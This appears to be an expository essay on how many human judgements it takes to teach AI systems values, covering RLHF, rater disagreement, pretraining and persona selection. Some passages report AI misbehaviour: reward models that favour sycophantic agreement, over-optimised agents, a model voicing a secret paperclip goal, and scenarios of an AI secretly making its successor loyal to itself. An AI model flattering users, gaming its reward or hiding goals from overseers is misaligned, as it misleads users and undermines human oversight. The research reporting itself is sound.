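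Finding the best strategies for this game takes a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and no longer had to assume that the human is rational. In their larger problems, the human's best strategy still included teaching.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that is enough to teach a learner. Each demonstration rules out some of the possible weights. For instance, if a walker makes a detour to avoid a grey square, grey squares must be worse than white ones. The teacher lists everything the learner has to rule out, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that rules out the most of what is left.

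An average of about 17 single moves was enough on grids of 81 squares with eight features, and the learner then chose wrongly in fewer than 1% of squares. Abbeel and Ng's formula, with eight features and the same tolerances as before, gives a requirement of about 9,200 complete demonstrations. The comparison is very rough, since their figure is a guarantee for unselected examples, but it shows how much choosing examples well could reduce the number needed.

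A learner can do even better if it assumes that the demonstrations were chosen to teach it. Brown and Niekum's program looks for a reward that would make the demonstrations both sensible and informative. If black squares were better than orange ones, a good teacher would have shown this, so without such an example the program infers that the two are probably equal. People similarly infer what a rule doesn't cover from the absence of complaints.

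The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the correct weights exactly, which no human does. Letting the machine choose the questions may be more realistic, because then a person only has to show what she would do in the situation it asks about. Brown and Niekum compared several ways of choosing questions, and the best came close to the teacher's results.

### Corrections, off switches and tidy rooms

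People also reveal what they want when they aren't demonstrating anything. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a machine can interpret many kinds of human behaviour with the same formula:

P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*′))).

Here *c* is what the person did, and *C* is the set of things she could have done. The sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. The function ψ translates each option into something the robot might do, and *r* is the reward for doing it. To interpret a new kind of evidence, a programmer has to decide what the person's options were and what each would mean for the robot.

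Suppose someone switches a robot off as it carries a vase towards the stairs, when she could have done nothing and let it continue. The robot can infer that she prefers stopping there to carrying on, and it can avoid similar situations in future. If she had pushed its arm to the left, she would have been choosing from all the pushes she could have given, so the robot could have learned more about what she wanted instead.

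Punishment needs more careful interpretation than Turing gave it. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how its performance compared with their expectations. A robot that has improved may therefore be punished for work that earned praise a week earlier. In Jeon and colleagues' model, a punishment means that the robot did worse than the person expected, though it may still have done fairly well.

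A robot can learn what people want from the state of a room, without seeing anyone or needing anyone to spend time teaching it. If it finds a spotless carpet between two doors and a worn path around it, people have probably been avoiding the carpet, and the robot should too. But somebody may have laid the carpet that morning, before anyone had a chance to walk on it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk. A machine that is wrong about what people could have done may also be wrong about what they want.

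Demonstrations and comparisons are useful at different stages of learning. A demonstration of ten moves, each in one of four directions, picks out one path from about a million, so it could carry up to 20 bits of information, although many paths reveal much the same thing about the reward. Choosing the better of two paths gives at most one bit but takes much less effort. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, the robot learned most from demonstrations at the beginning, when it knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for settling the details.

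## How many human judgements does it take to train a machine?

In 2017, researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 human judgements. In 2022, OpenAI taught a language model to follow instructions using rankings that yielded roughly 200,000 or more comparisons. A 2026 experiment matched the results of 200,000 simulated comparisons with fewer than 20,000. These counts measure how many judgements a machine needs to satisfy the people judging it, which it can sometimes do before it has learned what they value.

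### How training from comparisons works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people can see which of two attempts comes closer. Their method, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

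1. The machine produces two outputs, A and B, and a person picks the better one.
2. A reward model learns to give every output a score *r*, so that the scores predict people's choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the machine on those scores.

The second step relies on a formula for the probability that a person will choose A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

This is the noisy-choice model for two options. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If A and B have equal scores and the person picks A, training raises A's score relative to B's. This adjustment is a tenth as strong if the model already gave A a 95% chance of being picked.

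The reward model saves people time because its scores replace most of their judgements. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the machine did.

Developers usually also penalise the machine for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the third step then gives

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(*b* × *r*),

where *b* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If *b* is 2 and one answer scores 1 unit more than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 7.4.

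### What one judgement is worth

If A is better than B by 1 unit, then according to the formula a rater will pick A 73% of the time. A learner that starts with no idea which output is better has 1 bit of uncertainty. After one judgement it still has a 27% chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.84 bits. The judgement has therefore supplied only about 0.16 bits, well below Turing's limit of one bit per reward or punishment, which a judge who never makes mistakes would reach.

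Asking more people helps, but slowly. An output is 99% likely to be the better one once it is five votes ahead, which takes about 11 independent judgements on average. Clearer cases need fewer judgements. With a gap of 3 units, raters pick the better output 95% of the time, and each judgement provides about 0.72 bits of information.

The one use of raters' mistakes is to help estimate the size of the gap between two options. If 73 raters out of 100 pick A, the gap is probably about 1 unit. If all 100 pick A, it could be 5 units or 50.

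### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues made the 900 judgements for the backflip themselves, in less than an hour, by comparing video clips one or two seconds long. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* calls this "900 bits of feedback". The true figure is lower, because the researchers' model assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, if every answer picked one of the two clips, the judgements provided at most about 640 bits. This is roughly half of what a pupil who knows English would need to learn the poem "Casabianca".

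A chatbot has to handle almost any request, not just master a single skill like a backflip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts.

A ranking of four outputs contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total number of comparisons was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. But many of these comparisons follow from others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could carry.

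The raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

### A tenth of the judgements

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using human judgements. In the older way, the developer collects all the comparisons first, then fits the reward model, then trains the language model. In the newer way, the developer updates both models after every 64 comparisons, so raters always judge answers like those the model currently gives. The newer way, which depended on three innovations, did as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as the older way did with 200,000.

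The first is an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to every training signal. Before the nudge, the signal for an answer is the probability that it beats its rival, minus one half, so an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding the nudge prevented the collapse.

The reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, using 100 small attached networks that each have a different random starting point. Their predictions tend to differ where the choices so far leave the answer uncertain.

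Finally, the program uses those differences to choose its questions. The language model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the rater sees the two on which the networks disagree most. One prompt asked whether a comment about watery foods was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since choosing between them reveals almost nothing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

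Asghari and colleagues expect a million choices to achieve what would otherwise take a billion, but this is a projection from fitted curves. All the choices were simulated by a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human feedback. The simulation used the same formula that the learner used to interpret the choices, so the learner's assumptions about its rater were exactly right. They never would be with people, who disagree with each other and sometimes have circular preferences.

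Choosing which questions to ask may help much less when the raters are real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that, with a crowd of real people as raters, none of the methods tested did better with chosen questions than with random ones. This is probably because the crowd contained groups with different preferences. Christiano and colleagues also found that choosing questions by disagreement among reward models made some tasks harder to learn. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises a similar concern about modern language models.

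By contrast, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got comparable or better results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* with as little as a sixth of the usual data. Choosing questions well does reduce the data needed in some settings, but a tenfold reduction can't be counted on.

### Written reviews instead of clicks

A rater who explains a verdict gives the machine much more to learn from than one who gives only the verdict. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and a stronger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments in AI alignment. An expert reviewed some of the outputs in detail, and a second copy of the same model used the reviews to score the rest. Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement they got when the expert scored every output.

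Putting the expert's advice into the scoring model's instructions took the fewest reviews. For the story writer, this achieved up to 35% of the possible improvement with about 3,000 reviews, a fiftieth of the number needed for full supervision. Fine-tuning the scoring model on the reviews achieved about 80% of the improvement with as little as a twentieth of the reviews needed for full supervision, and all of it with a third.

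Fine-tuning Haiku produced the whole improvement with a tenth as many reviews. But adding advice to the instructions produced only about 35% of it, no better than the 39% produced when a copy of Haiku scored the work without advice. A stronger model may have already learned most of what such advice contains.

The reasons in the reviews mattered, because when the scoring model for the stories learned only from the expert's numbers, training against it went wrong within 200 steps. But choosing which outputs to send for review did not affect how well the scoring model matched the expert.

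The "expert" in both experiments was a stronger language model, so the study doesn't measure human effort. If a person spent 20 minutes on each review and one minute on each comparison, 3,000 reviews would take 1,000 hours and 20,000 comparisons would take about 330 hours. The minutes per item are guesses, but on these figures the reviews would take about three times as long.

### Why more judgements help less and less

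Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured how much each one improved a language model's answers. If the training is allowed to push hard enough, the improvement grows roughly as

√(log *M*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons. This is extremely slow. If the improvement were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 would increase it by only 11%. To double the improvement from 600 comparisons, a developer would need 600⁴, or about 130 billion. A tenfold saving in judgements may therefore correspond to only slightly better answers.

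This is because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and the best of a large random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. The tallest person in a city of a million is only a little taller than the tallest in a town of ten thousand. A large reward model simulated the raters here too. The logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse.

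For some sets of possible values, no finite number of judgements is enough. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove this in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* for a simple case in which every answer is either good or bad and the raters make no mistakes. The result depends on how many pairs of answers a learner could face where every combination of verdicts is still possible. A finite amount of data is enough to choose good answers as reliably as the developer wants if and only if that number has an upper limit.

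If dinner guests must apologise after a certain delay, the largest number of cases whose verdicts can vary independently is one. The verdict on a guest who is 10 minutes late could go either way, as could the verdict on one who is 30 minutes late, but no single cut-off requires an apology from the first and not from the second. If the verdict on each new situation could be independent of all the others, raters would have to judge every situation separately. A pretrained language model needs far fewer judgements because it already treats many cases as related.

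### What the raters agree on

Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters' choices and tested them on others'. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model can predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater can.

However, the raters were following the researchers' instructions. During training, they put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what they really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligns the model with a specific group of people, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

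Many disagreements between raters are about what counts as better, and are not mistakes that more judgements would average away. If they were all mistakes, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater picks the better output about 84% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied a collection of comparisons in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. Even where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of cases.

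Despite these differences, Jha got the same ranking of six language models from both groups' judgements. The differences may matter more in training, where a reward model learns from each comparison, but Jha didn't test this.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of raters who prefer direct answers and 40% who prefer careful qualifications. The comparison formula turns this split into a score gap of 0.41 in favour of directness. The gap would be the same if every rater mildly preferred directness, so the reward model's scores don't distinguish a divided population from a nearly indifferent one. Training then amplifies the majority preference. If the model originally gave each kind of answer half the time and *b* is 5, it will give direct answers 88% of the time after training.

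One remedy is to keep each rater's judgements separate. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends this so that developers can fit reward models that represent several groups at once. It also cites an analysis which found that, after 2022, developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their raters were. The comparisons in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) come from people in five countries, with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Personalised models would go further, but each user or group would have to supply some judgements of its own. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that even a method designed for diversity can fail if it ends by selecting one answer when several were acceptable.

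Separate records don't resolve conflicts within a single rater's judgements. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), 1,095 people rated answers on several qualities, and 20.8% of the answers rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic. If raters only pick the better answer, their choices don't show how they weighed emotional awareness against toxicity.

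### Flattery

If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, more judgements only reproduce that tendency more exactly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this can happen even with unlimited comparisons.

They also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

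A small bias in the scores can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. Suppose that before training a model agrees with users' mistakes 20% of the time, and that agreeing scores 0.5 units more than correcting them. With *b* at 4, training raises that rate to 65%.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. In this example, a penalty of 0.5 would bring the rate back to 20%. They prove that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing the increase, but they haven't tested it in full training. The correction also requires a program that can detect agreement reliably. People often express agreement by what they leave out, and a model trained to score well could learn forms of flattery that the program misses.

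### Training too hard on the scores

Even with unbiased raters, a reward model only approximates their judgement. As the machine is trained further against the reward model, more of its outputs score well because of the model's errors. Its scores keep rising while the quality of its work levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the beginning of training, the machine sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to win any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Asking for new comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this, because people could judge the strange behaviour when it appeared.

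The other common remedy is to limit how far the machine moves from its original behaviour. Aouad and colleagues calculate that if *K* measures this distance and *M* is the number of comparisons, the achievable improvement grows as the square root of the smaller of *K* and log *M*. The limit on *K* should therefore grow with log *M*. A tighter limit leaves some of the raters' information unused, while a looser one risks over-optimisation.

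Both remedies need more human judgement. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Someone also has to notice when quality starts to fall. When Ye and Benton put the expert's advice into the instructions, they used most of the expert's reviews to check for over-optimisation and choose between scoring models, which left relatively few for teaching.

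### Work that raters cannot assess

Training on human judgements assumes that people can tell which output is better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this by asking people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%.

Dividing the work between the AI and people gave the best results. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was least confident about, while the human majority was right on 71.3% of them. Leaving just these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3% and cut the number of sentences they had to check by 85%.

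Giving the raters search results and quotations that the AI had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. But when the raters also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As the raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made their judgements worse.

Jain and colleagues could discover this because careful human checkers had already established which sentences were accurate. If a moral question is too hard for the raters, there may be no established answer to check theirs against, so a developer could not easily tell whether the AI was improving the raters' judgement or only persuading them to agree with it.

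## How much has a language model learned about values before it is trained to behave?

A language model learns to predict hundreds of billions of words before raters judge any of its answers, and many of those words are about what people want, praise and resent. Current models can estimate how Americans judge everyday behaviour more accurately than almost any individual American can. Later training seems to draw heavily on this knowledge, which helps to explain why a thousand examples can change a model's manner so much.

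### Why predicting text requires knowledge of values

People in texts often react to each other, so a program that predicts text well has to predict their reactions. Suppose a story contains the words "When Maya found out that her brother had read her diary, she was", and the next word is "furious". Pretraining penalises the model by −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that has learned only that a word for a mood is likely to follow might give "furious" 1%, for a penalty of 6.6 bits. A model that has also learned how people feel when someone reads their diary might give it 30%, for a penalty of 1.7 bits. Training pushes both models towards predicting that Maya will think her brother did something wrong, even though nobody has told them that reading someone's diary is wrong.

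Continuing a longer passage requires more of a model. *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To complete this story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes.

The same training also teaches a model about bad values, because the model has to predict what a bully says as well as what the victim says. Pretraining therefore teaches the model about many people's values without making it favour the good ones.

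Researchers look for this knowledge with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a network's internal activity whether a sentence has some property. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 snapshots of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, from early in its pretraining. After about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training, the probe began to distinguish sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from ones like "She greeted the woman". This may only mean the model had learned which words are morally loaded.

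A harder test used pairs such as lying to one's parents to *protect* a younger brother and lying to them to *humiliate* him. The probe began to separate these after about 10 billion tokens, less than 1% of the finished model's training text. It began to detect scrambled grammar at roughly the same stage. A probe trained on three kinds of pair also worked on a fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. Reblitz-Richardson skipped three standard checks on such probes, so the timing is approximate.

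Larger studies support the same conclusion. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), seven pretrained models all distinguished five areas of morality, and later training changed this structure but did not create it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, reports that the way models relate these areas reflects the statistics of their training text. When values conflict, the models represent the conflict rather than a settled answer.

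### Predicting what people find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models with individual people, using ratings of 37 behaviours in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average rating for every combination.

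GPT-4.5 missed the average by 0.68 points on a typical question, a smaller error than any of the 555 people made. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by 0.76, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87, and each of these was closer than at least 98% of the people. When the models' estimates were rounded to whole numbers, like the people's ratings, all four were still closer than at least 96% of the people.

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average opinion while the people gave their own. Someone who thinks it is fine to cry on a bus may know that others disagree. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the norm. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. However, the models in the first study had gone through further training after pretraining, so their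 scores don't show how much they learned from pretraining alone.

The models also made similar mistakes. People rated reading in church at about 6.4, but three of the four models rated it 1.5 to 4.1 points lower. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. All four models underrated mumbling at the cinema by two to three points, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds negative, even though mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film.

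Shared mistakes limit what developers can gain by combining models. If *N* estimators are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates multiplies the typical error by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

Averaging the answers of four people with unrelated errors would halve the error. The correlations between the four models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of 0.49, so averaging their answers would cut the error by only about 21%, and no number of similar models could cut it by more than 30%. In the follow-up, too, averaging models helped little, averaging people helped a great deal, and combining models with people worked best.

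All these ratings came from the United States. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies and found that everyday norms differ between them. A model that learned from decades of mostly American text could be wrong about norms in other countries, or about customs that Americans have since relaxed. Even a model that estimates a norm well may not follow it.

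### A thousand examples

If pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training may only have to bring it out. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning a pretrained model on just 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, without any reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. They also preferred its answers to those of the same pretrained model fine-tuned on 52,000 other examples.

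Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use.

The study offers limited evidence about values, because only 13 of its 1,000 training examples showed the model how to refuse a harmful request. After training, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent.

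*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that such tests mostly measured conversational style, which requires only cosmetic changes. It argues that a model may need far more training to improve at reasoning or mathematics. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial".

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. They measure how hard a task is by the length of the shortest program that performs it to a given standard. If *C*(*T*) is that length for a task *T*, and *C*(*T* | *θ*) is the length when the program can also use a pretrained model *θ*, then the model contains

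*C*(*T*) − *C*(*T* | *θ*)

bits of information about the task. The hypothesis then means that for many difficult tasks, *C*(*T* | *θ*) is small.

A program of 151 kilobytes, or about 1.2 million bits, was enough to get strong results in mathematics, translation and following instructions. This is small by computing standards but a hundred times the 12,000 bits that a child could receive from bare moral corrections during childhood. The tasks did not include learning values, so the figure for values is unknown.

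The results also partly support the critics. The program often had to be megabytes or gigabytes long to get the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained. After later training, a far shorter program achieved the same performance. Later training therefore matters, even when it only makes existing abilities easier to reach.

### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues apply a similar idea to conduct. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

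In the strictest version of this view, each training example is evidence about which character is speaking:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character).

Suppose a polite, honest answer is ten times as likely from a considerate character as from a rude one. Three such answers multiply the odds in favour of the considerate character by 1,000, so training can select a character very quickly. But examples can't separate characters who would give the same answers. Ada, who hates upsetting her parents, and Bo, who only avoids getting caught, behave identically while someone is watching. If pretraining made a character like Ada four times as likely as one like Bo, a million examples of good behaviour under supervision would leave the odds at four to one.

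Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong, but they have evidence for the general idea. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal. Its later training probably didn't encourage that goal, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text describing an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When they told the model to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had given it no examples of such answers.

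Other evidence suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. The model assigned an 88% probability to the coin result that led to the task it liked and 1% to the other. The pretrained version usually had no such bias, so later training had affected more than the words the model writes for the Assistant. Small models have also learned, apparently from scratch, to solve hard chess puzzles during fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training after pretraining could make the selection account less accurate.

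### Changing what the text says about AI

If later training selects among characters learned in pretraining, developers could improve the options by adding better characters to the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a fairly small model on about 550 billion tokens each. The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added AI-written stories, articles and reports, which made up about 1% of the text. AI systems behaved badly in the material added for one version and well in the material added for the other.

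They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in the first column of results below but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Misalignment rate, situations covered | Misalignment rate, situations not covered |
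|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, which a model trained without such text never sees. The fall from 40% to 6% suggests that the models learned more than the answers to particular questions. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, so the two sets may be quite similar.

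The effect survived later training. After the same fine-tuning and preference training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model had a misalignment rate of 34%, compared with 9% for the one with good examples. But the safety examples in the later training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception by AI, so better-chosen examples might have narrowed the gap further.

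After later training, the model that had learned from the bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

Good examples also helped when they were added late. A model given 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of pretraining had a misalignment rate of 15.2% after later training, compared with 13.2% for a model given about eleven times as many throughout pretraining. Both methods lowered scores on tests of general ability by a few points. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and they tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting well over a long task.

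### When values shift during later training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give more weight to fine-tuning. At many points in training, they asked models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and recorded whether answers were supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of the change came in the first 9% of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, another popular dataset, raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15.

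Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed these stances much less, usually because both answers expressed nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that clearly differed in values, training on them shifted the model's stances. These results fit the selection account fairly well. The WildChat answers came from an older OpenAI model known for being noncommittal, and a few of them may be enough to bring out a noncommittal character.

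Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, looked at a conflict between values. Suppose a friend has baked a terrible cake and asks what you think. Murthy and colleagues score each possible reply by

*U* = *w*₁ × informativeness + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × the impression it gives of the speaker's priorities.

They estimated a model's three weights from the replies it chose, and repeated this throughout preference training. They did this for all eight combinations of two starting models, two collections of feedback and two training methods.

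The weights the models gave to different values changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the training method. For example, Qwen gave more weight to informativeness than Llama did, whichever feedback it received. Murthy and colleagues attribute this partly to pretraining. But both starting models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, which could also explain the difference and would agree with Bhatia's results.

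### Why a better starting point saves judgements

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) show in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* how existing knowledge can speed up the learning of values. They gave simple learning programs 50 short descriptions of actions, which people had rated for morality from 0 to 100. Each program repeatedly chose an action from a small selection, received its rating, and used this to guess the ratings of similar actions. Each program took its measure of how similar actions are from a different language model, and could not change that measure.

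A simplified calculation shows why similarity matters. Suppose the program has learned that stealing sweets scores 20 and giving up a seat scores 90, and now considers taking a colleague's pen. If it treats this as 0.8 similar to stealing sweets and 0.1 similar to giving up a seat, its guess is

(0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 90) / 0.9 ≈ 28.

With similarities of 0.3 and 0.6, the guess would be 67, and it would probably take the pen.

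The more closely a program's similarities matched people's, the better its choices were, and the less often it chose an action with a rating below 50 while it was learning. A closer match also helped it do better on 25 actions for which it had received no ratings. The pattern held for judgements of honesty, fairness and most of the other qualities that Wynn and colleagues tested. In simulations, programs given badly corrupted similarities did worse than programs given none.

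Wynn and colleagues' results suggest that a pretrained model needs fewer human judgements if it already groups actions roughly as people do, although the study used a small set of actions and ratings from English-speaking Americans.

### Fast learning, or the last step of slow learning?

A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 22 million by age four and 100 million by eighteen. The daily figure is a guess, but doubling it would make little difference to the comparison.

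The 550 billion tokens in Tice's experiment make about 410 billion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. This is about 4,000 times what the eighteen-year-old has heard, and a child hearing words at the same pace would need 75,000 years to hear them all. Developers train larger models on trillions of tokens, and hearing 10 trillion would take the child about 1.4 million years. By contrast, LIMA's 1,000 examples contained about 560,000 words, which a child would hear in 37 days.

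The strongest argument that fine-tuning is only the last step starts from these totals. LIMA learned a great deal about how to answer questions from those 37 days only because of what it already knew. A newborn would learn almost nothing about it from them. Even the early moral learning in OLMo was slow by human standards. It took about 8 billion words before a probe could separate a protective lie from a humiliating one, over 350 times as many as a child hears by age four, when children already separate moral rules from conventions. Children also see faces, feel pain and find out what happens when they hit someone, which may help explain why the model needs more text, but its learning was still slow.

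The best argument for leaving pretraining out of the count is that people usually ignore earlier preparation when they judge how fast someone learns. A nurse who picks up the customs of a new hospital in a week has learned them quickly, even though she relied on thirty years of dealing with people. Children start with whatever evolution built into their brains, but people don't count the time that took as part of childhood. Pretraining also needs no moral teacher, because people wrote the text for other reasons. A developer does it once and can then fine-tune the result for many purposes, so the new human effort for each value can be very small.

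For someone who already has a pretrained model, the second way of counting is more useful, because it measures how much more training the next lesson will take. It doesn't show that a machine could learn values from as little experience as a child has. It may also make teaching look easier than it is, if the values developers have taught quickly were mostly ones the text already contained.

Values that are rare in human writing would be a better test. Marks and colleagues give the example of being comfortable being switched off or modified, which few fictional characters are. Tice and colleagues used 500 million tokens, over 600 times as many as LIMA, to make a model more likely to choose well in situations of this kind. They didn't test whether far fewer would have been enough.

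## Does explaining principles and reasons make teaching faster?

Explanations can reduce the number of examples a model needs in fine-tuning. In experiments from May 2026, models that had first trained on explanations of the intended behaviour needed only a tenth to a sixtieth as many examples as models that had not. In other experiments that year, giving reasons made little difference, or a few contrary examples undid the effect. Language models wrote most of the explanatory text, so part of the human effort had already gone into training those models.

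### From lists of principles to explanations

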